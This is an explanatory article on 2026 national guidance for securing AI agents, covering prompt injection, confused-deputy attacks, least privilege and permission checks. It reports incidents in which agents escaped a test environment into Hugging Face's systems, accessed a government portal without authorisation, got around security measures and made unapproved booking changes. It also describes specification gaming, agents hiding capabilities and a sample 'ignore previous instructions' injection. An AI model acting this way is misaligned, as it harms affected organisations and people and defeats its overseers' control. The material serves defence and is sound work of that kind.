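# Securing AI agents: least privilege, bounded pilots and supply-chain risk in national cyber-security guidance

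## What AI agents are and what the national guidance covers

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, without a person directing each step. A tool is any software the agent can call to read data or take an action, such as an email client, a database or a payment service. A person still has to send a letter drafted by a chatbot, but an agent with access to an email account can send the letter itself, so an error can reach the recipient before anyone has read the draft.

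In 2026 national cyber-security agencies began to publish advice on deploying AI agents. The central text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the "joint guidance"), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, followed it with a summary in May and interim advice in August. The agencies want organisations to start small, use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give an agent broad or unrestricted access.

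### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model (LLM), which on its own can only take in text and generate more text. ASD and its partners name four things that surround the model in an agent: external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Data sources are the documents, databases and web pages from which the agent draws information. Memory holds what the system keeps from one step or session to the next, and a planning workflow breaks a goal into steps and revises them as results come in. Some systems also create sub-agents to handle narrower pieces of the work, and can do so without a person asking.

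The designer also gives the agent a goal and a set of triggers, the conditions that make it act. The agencies give "minimise downtime for this server" as an example of a goal. A trigger might be an incoming email or a certain hour of the night, so an agent can start work when nobody is at a keyboard.

The agencies' list has no separate entry for the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. In a mid-2026 update on using AI to find and fix software weaknesses, ASD (2026) described the harness as the orchestration layer around one or more models, responsible for planning, tool use, checking outputs and coordinating several agents. Citing benchmark results, ASD argued that a well-built harness can matter as much to capability as the model inside it, and that mid-tier models in a good harness can match the results of the best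 models. An organisation that assesses only the model has therefore assessed only part of what it is about to deploy. Firm limits on an agent belong in the harness or in the systems beyond it, because a rule in ordinary code gives the same answer each time, whereas a model can produce different actions from identical prompts.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department asks an agent to find the overdue invoice from the company's stationery supplier and email the supplier to ask for two more weeks to pay. A typical agent would handle the request roughly like this.

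1. The harness assembles the model's input. It joins the operator's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, anything relevant from memory and the clerk's sentence, all of it as text.
2. The model generates a tool call, a short structured piece of text with the name of a tool and the details to pass to it. Here it is a search of the invoice database for the supplier's name and the status "overdue". Nothing has yet happened outside the model.
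3. The harness checks the call against its rules. One common rule is an allowlist, a list of the only permitted tools, actions or destinations. If the invoice search is on the list, the harness sends the query to the database together with a key that proves the agent's identity.
4. The database returns the invoice record, and the harness adds it to the model's input as more text.
5. The model generates a second call, this time for an email to the address in the record. The harness runs the call, refuses it, or holds it until the clerk approves.
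6. The email service returns a confirmation. The model generates a closing line for the clerk, and the loop ends.

The system took two actions that the clerk's one-sentence request did not spell out. The database checked the key, but that check could not show whether the query began with the clerk, an error by the model or an intruder. The supplier wrote some of the text in the invoice record and so, in effect, part of the model's input. A larger task would repeat the same loop many times and might pass some of the turns to sub-agents, and the clerk would see only the last line.

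### The security terms

A privilege is a right to read, change or run something in a computer system. The invoice agent needs the right to read invoices and the right to send email. A credential is a key, token, certificate or password that proves identity and unlocks privileges. Anyone who holds a credential can usually use every privilege it unlocks, so stealing an agent's key is nearly as useful to an attacker as controlling the agent. ASD and its partners point out that attackers get hold of keys when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

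A system's attack surface is all the places where an outsider could try to get in or influence it. For the invoice agent, it includes the clerk's chat window, the invoice records, the tool descriptions, the memory and every connection between them. The agencies argue that each added component widens the attack surface. The example supports this, because a plain database search has no tool descriptions to tamper with and no memory to poison.

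Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator or user. If the supplier's invoice contained an instruction to forward the whole customer list to another address, the model might generate a tool call to do so. The agencies give the example of a phishing email whose malicious prompts lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They call the attack indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through a data source such as a web search. The weakness persists because a model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text.

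A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, systems and networks a program can reach. A sandbox for the invoice agent could allow connections only to the invoice database and the mail server. That would stop the agent from uploading the customer list to an unknown website, but not from emailing it as an attachment, because the agent needs email for its work.

The blast radius is everything that could be harmed if one agent, credential or component failed or an attacker gained control of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the NCSC's August advice told organisations to count not only passwords but also API keys (which let one program call another), OAuth grants (a user's permission for one service to act in another), SSH keys (used for remote login) and sessions that are already logged in. An invoice agent that can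 read invoices and write only to known suppliers has a small blast radius. If someone runs the same agent under the finance manager's account to save time, the radius grows to include every payment the manager can make, even though the agent's task has not changed.

### The documents, their audiences and their status

The agencies could build on earlier guidance about AI security. The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* date from 2023, and the US National Security Agency's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* from April 2024. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute's standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline cyber-security requirements for AI models and systems in general, and the NCSC considers agentic systems to be within the standard's scope.

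ASD (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. ASD wrote it with the UK's and New Zealand's NCSCs, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and mainly covers agents built on LLMs. Its recommendations follow the life of a system. The agencies address the part on design to developers, the part on development to developers and vendors, and the parts on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. An organisation that buys a finished agent will find most of the advice meant for it in the second half, and can use the first half as a list of questions for the seller. An appendix sets out ordinary cyber-security measures that should be in place before an organisation deploys an agent. The guidance is general advice,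 disclaims liability and creates no legal duties.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web edition of the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), is dated 21 July and was last modified on 10 September, but it opens with almost the same words as the May text.

The joint guidance has two limitations. The agencies say that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work, yet advise organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Someone already running an agent in a power company's control room will find many useful controls in the document but no clear answer on whether to switch the agent off. The illustrative scenarios are also constructed, so they show step by step how a failure could plausibly unfold, but not how often such failures happen.

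The NCSC published its own summary on 15 May as a blog post, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), which New Business reprinted in full. The post is for anyone involved in designing, developing, deploying or operating agents, and a manager can read it in a few minutes. The NCSC is more direct here about the option of not using AI. It asks organisations to consider whether they need AI for the process at all, or whether they could simplify the process, drop it or automate it in a less risky way. It also says that an organisation that cannot understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions is not ready to deploy the agent.

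Over the summer, AI companies disclosed that their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests, some of them on the open internet. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded in an August NCSC statement. He called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, and warned that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough. On 11 August, ASD (2026) issued a notice on agents that take unexpected actions. ASD extended its advice to individuals, saying that they too should use agents only for low-risk tasks, and asked providers of online services to consider that other people's agents might find and exploit weaknesses in their systems.

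The NCSC's interim advice followed on 20 August, again as a blog post. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup: new AI agent risks and how to address them*, a digest from the chartered accountants' institute, says it is for system designers and operators who build the environments in which agents run, in organisations of every size, including the public sector. The advice puts more emphasis on containment than before. It tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model or the agent framework, to restrict network connections, to give each agent its own identity and to be able to halt it at once. Press accounts differ on when the NCSC recommends a sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine ties the recommendation of a robust sandbox to higher-risk deployments, while Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC always wants agents in one. The difference affects costs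 for an organisation with a modest, low-risk agent, which should check the NCSC's own wording before deciding.

The NCSC has said that formal guidance will supersede the August post. Press coverage since then has not reported its publication, but readers should check for it before acting on the interim advice. The NCSC's September advice is separate. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes it as advice for security teams that want to use agents in their own defensive work, including a way to estimate how risky an automated action would be.

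ASD has also published several documents related to the joint guidance. One covers how harnesses affect security, governance and operational risk. Another is an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, where misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. ASD published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November for the senior leaders who authorise and govern tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. It covers riskier tests, in which a model can run code or use credentials and networks, or testers have deliberately weakened its safeguards. ASD states that this publication does not cover agents in production (everyday use), and refers readers to the joint guidance for the broader risks.

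In mid-October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published a document with a similarly narrow focus. It covers practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies noted that these may also apply to deployers. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga objects that the practices leave out the organisations affected by incidents, and that their definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection. He has services to sell in this field, but if he reads the definition correctly, the practices will be of little help to a company worried about malicious instructions hidden in an invoice. For everyday deployments, the joint guidance and the NCSC's interim advice remain the texts to work from.

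### Five groups of risk and eight practical steps

ASD and its partners sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than its task requires, or an attacker steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration: insecure choices at set-up, such as unvetted components or permission checks that run only once, leave openings for later.
- Behaviour: an agent misreads its goal, finds a harmful shortcut, deceives its overseers or follows an attacker's instructions.
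- Structure: the links between agents, tools and outside services allow one fault or intrusion to spread.
- Accountability: opaque decisions and scattered logs make it hard to establish what caused an action and who must answer for it.

The groups overlap, as one of the agencies' scenarios shows. An organisation sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad rights to change files. A malicious insider, who is not in the privileged IT group, asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting a record that investigators might have needed. The agencies put this scenario in the behaviour group, but the agent could delete the logs only because someone had given it the right to do so. Narrower privileges would have prevented the damage however the model handled the request. The grouping is therefore best used as a checklist for finding problems,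 since it is a poor guide to which control will fix them.

For the controls, the NCSC's May post, in the New Business reprint, has a list of eight practical steps:

- Apply least privilege: give an agent only the minimum access it needs, for the shortest time.
- Limit scope: constrain what it can access, which actions it can take and when.
- Avoid long-lived credentials: use temporary ones where possible, and revoke elevated access once the task is complete.
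- Use secure defaults: build applications that start from safe settings, communicate over secure protocols and include suitable validation.
- Understand dependencies: keep the supply-chain risk under control wherever a component, model, tool or integration comes from a third party.
- Monitor behaviour: look for unusual activity across tools, workflows and connected systems.
- Threat-model the deployment: work out how someone could misuse or manipulate the system, or how it could behave unexpectedly.
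- Plan for incidents: make sure that response plans cover an agent's failure, its misuse and loss of control over it.

Most of these eight steps would appear in advice on any business software, and the NCSC acknowledges that many of the risks are not new. Two of its most important recommendations appear in the body of the post rather than in the list. The first is to begin with tightly bounded pilots on clearly defined tasks. The second is to decide, before the agent uses real systems or data, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

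## Why acting through tools changes the security problem

The first argument for separate guidance on agents is that an outsider can manipulate an agent through the text it reads. The second is that an agent can go beyond its task while pursuing the goal its operator set, even without outside interference.

### An outsider manipulates the agent

The argument about manipulation has three premises and a conclusion:

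1. A language model does not reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the data it should only process.
2. Agents read text that outsiders write, such as emails, web pages and invoices.
3. Agents hold privileges that those outsiders lack.
4. Whoever writes the text may therefore be able to use the privileges.

A hidden instruction does harm only if the model generates the matching tool call and the harness, or the system behind it, carries the call out. An organisation can therefore prevent the harm at several points. It can restrict the agent to reading text from its own user, which leaves an outsider nowhere to put an instruction. It can also limit the agent to actions the outsider could already take, so that a successful injection gains the outsider nothing.

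ASD and its partners illustrate the danger with a procurement agent that approves purchases and writes to vendors on its own. To keep the work moving, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them. An attacker then takes control of a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests, which the agent carries out with its own privileges. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do, and no alert goes off. The logs record every action under the agent's trusted identity, so the actions look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

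The agencies call this pattern a confused deputy, a name the computer scientist Norm Hardy gave it in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that a party with less authority tricks into using its authority on that party's behalf. In the scenario, the attacker never needs to steal the agent's key, because the payment system, like the invoice database in the previous section, checks the agent's rights but not who prompted the request.

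The confused deputy problem can arise without hidden text. The insider who asked a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs did so openly, and the agent had rights that he lacked. In both scenarios, the program that responds has more authority than the person asking.

The procurement scenario also shows why a tool's own risk rating is a poor guide to the danger it poses. A tool that can do little by itself can be used to access the company's bank account once its output reaches an agent with permission to make payments.

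### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection

The security concern depends largely on the premise that models do not reliably separate instructions from data. If developers could build a model that always did, an outsider's text would be harmless even to an agent with broad privileges. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that ASD doubts they can and advises putting controls in the harness.

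The NCSC published a detailed case for a similar but more cautious view in December 2025, written by David C, its technical director for platforms research. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* addresses security professionals who know SQL injection, an older weakness in websites, and assume that the same fix will work for prompt injection.

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the query does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the website gives the database a query with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot. The database never interprets that value as part of the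 command.

An LLM has no separate slot for data. In David C's example, a recruitment system instructs a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's line as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. Developers can train a model to give priority to the recruiter's instruction, mark the CV as data or run software that looks for injection attempts. These measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated as SQL injection can be.

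The phrase "may never" is less definite than the iTnews headline, and it allows for steady improvement. Microsoft found that marking data sections can make injection harder, and David C says even wrapping outside text in simple tags can help. He has less faith in filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

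Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US standards institute NIST, makes the stronger claim that some prompt will always get past an AI system's guardrails, even if the designer adds a rule for each failure. As Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences* reports, his paper in *IEEE Security & Privacy* uses mathematical logic linked to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and that adding more axioms still leaves others unprovable. Vassilev treats guardrails as a similar finite set.

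Even if the analogy with Gödel holds in full, a proof that such a prompt exists does not provide the prompt or show whether an attacker would need ten attempts or ten million to find one. A company deciding whether to let an agent read customer emails needs some idea of that number.

A single success rate from security tests is easy to misread. Suppose that a model follows one injected instruction in every hundred. If an attacker sends 100 emails, and each has the same independent chance of working, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 emails it is above 99%. Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same failed message again will probably achieve little, but an attacker who studies the failures and rewrites the text may do much better than one in a hundred. A low rate against a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence about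 an attacker who adapts. To interpret a success rate in a developer's documentation, readers need to know which attacks the testers used, how many attempts they made and whether they could adapt after a failure.

David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, so defenders may be able to spot one early from a run of failed tool calls in the logs.

AI developers do not claim to have solved the problem. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, lists defence against prompt injection among developers' remaining work. The security news site CyberScoop reported that AI companies increasingly acknowledge how persistent such weaknesses are, while saying that they are working on solutions. The admission is more credible because these companies would gain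 commercially from announcing a solution. In August 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier went further, writing in a passage reposted on Simon Willison's blog (2025) that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks. His statement does not cover models released since then, but the Forum still described the work as unfinished ten months later.

On this evidence, better models and better marking of data can make successful injections rarer, but nobody has produced an equivalent of the parameterised query. Organisations that deploy agents should therefore plan for some injections to succeed.

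David C suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check the requester's rights before each action. That check can't be built into an LLM, because the model does not keep a reliable record of whose words led to which part of its output, so it has to be done outside the model, in ordinary code. He cites 2025 work by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major attempts to contain prompt injection through system design.

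He also suggests estimating the damage by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. For the invoice agent in the previous section, that means assuming a supplier can search the company's invoices and send email from its address. If the company could not accept that outcome, it should narrow the agent's access or conclude that an LLM is the wrong technology for the job.

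Security researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of their owners had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies will repeat the pattern as they build generative AI into most of their applications. They could be worse off this time, because the website owners had a complete remedy available.

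### The agent exceeds its task with no attacker

An organisation could shut out every malicious instruction and still face harm from its own agent. The argument for this also has three premises:

1. A goal, as the operator states it, captures only part of what the operator wants.
2. The model generates steps that seem likely to achieve the stated goal, including steps that the operator never foresaw.
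3. The agent has the privileges to carry out those steps, or can find a weakness that lets it do so.
4. An agent can therefore cause harm although nobody has attacked it.

ASD and its partners describe an agent tasked with keeping a computer system running as much as possible. Because installing security updates usually requires a restart, which counts as lost time, the agent might disable the updates. The system would then run for more of the time but become easier to break into with each missed update. The agencies call this specification gaming, where an agent meets its stated goal through a shortcut that defeats the goal's purpose.

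This goal is similar to the agencies' own example of one an agent might take from a user's directions, minimising a server's downtime. The operator could rule out that shortcut by adding that updates must stay on, but the agent might then postpone the restarts that complete the updates, or switch off a slow security scan. A server administrator knows without being told that the company wants all of these things to work, and few operators could write down everything an administrator takes for granted.

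The agencies describe related failures. An agent may misread an ambiguous request and pursue something nobody wanted. It may take extreme steps when nothing enforces a boundary. It may combine tools in an unexpected order, so that a small error turns into a large one. All of these can look like routine work to the systems the agent connects to, because a recognised program is using rights it has.

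Testing before deployment will catch some of this behaviour. However, the agencies warn that agents may act differently during an evaluation, and that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities. If a model's behaviour varies with signs of a test, a clean result is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software, whether or not the model is aware of anything.

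### The incidents of 2026

The clearest case from everyday use comes from ABC News in Australia, which reported on 10 August that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved either step. ASD issued its notice on unexpected actions by agents the next day and used the case to explain specification gaming. The harm was small, and one news report cannot establish how common such behaviour is. But it happened while a consumer was using an assistant for a chore, without an attacker or a laboratory test, and the person who lost a place had no connection with the agent.

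The best-known incident was far more serious. In July, OpenAI was testing the maximum cyber capability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. The models got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), they did so to obtain the solution to the benchmark test they had been given. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict higher-risk cyber activity, and ASD stressed that the test did not reflect normal deployment conditions.

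That caveat matters to a company with an agent in its accounts department, because the test was meant to show how much the models could do and doesn't estimate how often an agent with its safeguards on would attempt anything similar. But it offers the company limited reassurance, since safeguards against hacking are not designed to stop an agent from doing damage with rights someone has given it. OpenAI's outer defences also failed. In *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*, published in The Straits Times, Qasim Mithani, co-founder of the security firm depthfirst, noted that by OpenAI's own account its monitoring was not active during the incident. The monitoring could have flagged the problem more than a day before the breach. In its November publication on test environments, ASD similarly warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

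An incident at Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health insurance scheme, is harder to classify. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to one of its portals in June. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September.

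Press accounts disagree on what the agent was supposed to be doing. Business Standard's *When AI agents go rogue* says that OpenAI had set its agents to find weaknesses in systems, and that private data was accessed. The Straits Times says the agent broke into the portal because it needed information for its assigned task. Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT* says the portal held Medicare statistics, and gives collecting publicly available medical data as an example of a harmless goal that can lead to such an intrusion. The case resembles the Hugging Face test if the agent was looking for weaknesses, but if it was looking up statistics, it was doing what many companies want agents to do. ASD's reassurance about disabled safeguards concerned only the Hugging Face test, so it does not resolve the disagreement.

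OpenAI's later disclosures, which are its own account of what its agents did, lend some support to the look-up version. Business Standard reports that the company alerted "dozens" of institutions, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the Census Bureau and the Education Department, that its agents might have interacted improperly with their websites. OpenAI said the agents were generally looking for authoritative sources of public information, but some had tried to get around security measures. It described the government information they reached as public. Agents later published material from the Securities and Exchange Commission on another website, which OpenAI said was unintended.

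Nobody has published a rate that an organisation deploying agents could use to estimate its own risk. The Straits Times says that Anthropic, Meta and Google also reported incidents, and cites an Axios report that AI companies and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of cases of models acting in problematic ways. That description could cover anything from a break-in to a false statement about finished work, and the number means little without the total number of tasks the models carried out.

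The agencies responded to the incidents without waiting for such figures. The NCSC's August statement referred to both unsanctioned actions and, in some cases, "human-like deceptive behaviour". ASD addressed its misalignment alert to Australian organisations in general and included advice on reducing the risk. ASD's annual threat report, which The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* covered on 27 October, listed the unintended actions of AI agents and the testing of models among the new threats. It also recorded more than 4,400 warnings to organisations over the year, an increase of 80%. These warnings covered all kinds of potentially malicious activity, so the increase does not measure what agents have done.

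### What is new and what agents amplify

Despite both arguments, the agencies treat securing agents as part of ordinary IT security. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats. The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, with the usual identity and access controls, layered defences, continuous monitoring and incident plans. In its July notice, ASD added that AI-specific measures should complement established practice, not replace it.

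The procurement scenario involves three security problems that predate AI agents: excessive access, a permission review that happens only once, and systems that trust each other without checking. Each has a familiar remedy. An agent makes the consequences worse because an employee with too much access may never use most of it, whereas an agent can use any of it, at any hour, as soon as its stated goal or an injected instruction leads it to.

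Agents also amplify weaknesses in other people's systems. Information Age argues that AI does not create the vulnerabilities in ageing software, but may change how quickly and persistently they are found. In 2025, 59% of Australian government entities told ASD that outdated technology was affecting their ability to put key security controls in place, and the UK government estimates that about 28% of its central systems are outdated. Santanu Dutt of the security company Zscaler told The Straits Times that tools that search continuously are now probing systems built to withstand slow attacks by people. His company sells defences against such tools, but the Medicare incident gives his description some support.

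Errors can also spread further. In another scenario from ASD and its partners, a small coordination flaw makes a group of agents repeatedly plan the same work until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. Engineers have long known about cascading failures in connected systems, but here the faulty output may be a fluent, plausible sentence, which would pass the kind of simple format check that catches a corrupted file.

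Agents seem to differ from ordinary software in two ways: they create a confused deputy problem that no programmer knows how to fix, and they may try to get around a refusal. When a conventional program lacks permission to open a file, it reports an error and stops, unless its author wrote another route into the code. An agent can generate other approaches and keep trying. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told The Straits Times that an agent with internet access therefore needs clear limits on which systems it may reach, what it may do after a refusal and when it must stop or ask a person. He wants technical controls to enforce those limits, because instructions alone are not enough.

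Human employees have both properties too. They fall for phishing emails, and some meet their targets by cutting corners. Companies respond with spending limits, second signatures and audits, and versions of all three can work for agents. ASD and its partners compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, meaning someone who abuses legitimate access. They also caution that rules designed for people do not always transfer well. One likely reason is that copies of an agent run on the same model, so a message that deceives one copy will probably deceive many of the others, while employees differ more in what they fall for.

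The agencies acknowledge that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems, and that security tools and standards for them are still immature. This is slightly at odds with their advice to rely on existing frameworks. Those frameworks cover most of what an organisation needs to do, but they fall short where they assume that a program with a valid identity is doing what its owner intended. A stolen password also breaks that assumption, but the owner can fix the problem by changing the password. Replacing an agent's credentials would not help if it has followed an injected instruction or found a harmful shortcut, because it was already using its proper credentials.

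The Frontier Model Forum divides the work between developers, who continue to improve the models' resistance to prompt injection, and deployers, who use established controls that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as isolation, least privilege and monitoring. An organisation that buys its agent can do little to improve the model's resistance, but it can decide what the agent is allowed to access. This limits the damage if the agent is manipulated or overreaches, unless it finds a weakness that gives it more access.

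## Least privilege: what an agent may reach

Least privilege, the first of the NCSC's eight practical steps, is one of the oldest ideas in computer security. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer listed it in 1974 among five design principles from his work on Multics, an early multi-user computer system. The wording people still quote came a year later, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, asked that every program and every user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, showed the same page to computer security students more than four decades later.

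Saltzer and Schroeder favored least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Both reasons hold whatever the cause, so the rule covers both a manipulated agent and one that overreaches by itself.

Least privilege is much harder to apply to an agent than to a fixed program. A payroll program reads the same staff table and writes to the same bank file every month, so an administrator can read its code, or watch it run, and list what it needs. An agent's steps depend on the request and on what it finds along the way. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *Progent*, a system for limiting agents' tool calls, give the example of an agent with an email tool. If the user asks it to send a colleague an update, it needs the right to send email. If the user asks for a summary of unread messages,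 it doesn't need that right, which a malicious message could exploit to leak the inbox.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that least privilege is hard to apply to agents because the model in effect represents all possible programs at once. A list of every privilege such a program might need would include all privileges. Many developers grant roughly that, giving an agent the same access to every tool regardless of the current task.

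Organisations often fail to apply the rule to fixed programs too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. An agent that uses a company's existing accounts will probably inherit some privileges it doesn't need.

Access to a tool is also only part of what needs limiting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels. For the invoice agent in the earlier sections, they would be:

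- Tools: whether the agent can see an email tool at all.
- Calls: whether the present step requires an email.
- Arguments (the details in a call): who may receive the email.
- Data: which fields of the invoice record come back to the model.
- Delegation: how much of this a sub-agent receives.

A company that stopped at the first level could not let the agent send email without letting it write to anyone.

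### Whose identity the agent uses

A system can limit an agent's privileges only if it can tell the agent apart from everyone else. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that receives privileges a "principal" and treated it as the unit of accountability. ASD and its partners want developers to make each agent a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys or certificates.

An agent that runs under an employee's account has all of that employee's access. The logs record its actions under the employee's name, and the company can't revoke the agent's access without revoking the employee's too.

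Parkinson and colleagues analyse a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a user's older-style access token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools there. In a reported attack of this type, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to copy its user's private repositories into public view. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented this. But that token would not let the agent do the user's next job, fixing a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

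An agent can act for a user, with rights the user delegates, or in its own name, with rights the organisation gives it. The clerk's request about an overdue invoice suits delegation because the database can check the rights of the person asking. A job that starts at two in the morning has no such person, so the agent has to act in its own name.

An agent that acts in its own name risks making its rights available to everybody who can talk to it, which is the confused deputy problem again. ASD and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it should see only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both bots may have valid identities of their own, but their access isn't tied to the person asking. An agent can have both its own identity and access tied to the user if it proves who it is and shows whom it is acting for. The logs then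 record both names.

The agencies also want organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, which ties each identity to its authorised roles. Operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key it doesn't list. The comparison can uncover an unregistered agent, or a registered one that stopped running months ago but whose key still works. It won't uncover an agent running under an employee's account, because the systems it connects to identify it as the employee.

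A role is a named bundle of rights, such as "invoice reader", that an administrator can assign to many agents. Roles make permissions easier to manage, but each role must include the rights for every task its holder might do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore advises developers to tie permissions to the current task "rather than to a persistent agent identity". An agent can still have a persistent identity to establish who is accountable, while its current task determines what it may do.

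ASD and its partners also recommend separating roles within a system, giving "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" as examples. In an accounts department, a reader agent could have read-only access to invoices, while an actuator agent could send emails but not open invoices. An instruction hidden in an invoice would then reach an agent that has no email tool. This works only if the reader passes the actuator narrowly defined data, such as an invoice number and a due date. If it passes on free text, the hidden instruction can reach the actuator too.

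### The intersection rule

These limits on the agent, the user and the task combine into one rule:

allowed = agent's rights ∩ requesting user's rights ∩ rights the task needs

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets". Each set contains pairs of an operation and a resource, such as "delete" and "firewall log", and a tool call may run only if its pair is in all three sets. The joint guidance tells organisations to limit each agent to the minimum for its task, to check the caller's identity against groups of users or agents, and to verify authorisation afresh for every request, though it does not state the rule in this form.

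The agencies' case of the patching agent, which deleted the firewall logs because an insider without IT privileges asked it to, is a good test of the rule. The table shows how the rule would treat the deletion in that case and in three variations.

| Who asks, and for what | Agent may delete logs? | User may delete logs? | Task needs it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider asks for a patch and a log clean-up | Yes | No | Yes, if the request defines the task | Refused |
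| Administrator asks for a patch; hidden text asks for the clean-up | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Administrator asks for a patch and a log clean-up | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the request defines the task | Allowed |
| The same request, to an agent with no write access to logs | No | Yes | Yes, if the request defines the task | Refused |

The user term stops the insider, but the task term might not. He openly asked for the clean-up, so software that infers the task from his words would probably include it.

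The position is reversed when the user is an administrator. Suppose she asks only for the patch, and its release notes contain an instruction to delete the logs. Both she and the agent have the right to delete them, so only a check on what the task requires can prevent the deletion. Administrators often run an organisation's most powerful agents, so a company that checks only the agent's and the user's rights has no protection from prompt injection where it could do the most damage.

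The task term is reliable only if something other than the working model sets it. If the model decides what the task needs after reading the release notes, the hidden text can widen the task as easily as it can prompt the deletion. A person, or software that sees the request before any outside text arrives, should therefore list the needed rights, and ordinary code should enforce the list.

If an administrator herself asks an agent to delete logs, whether from malice or carelessness, the limits on the user and the task both allow it. Only a limit on the agent can stop her from using it to destroy evidence. ASD and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs.

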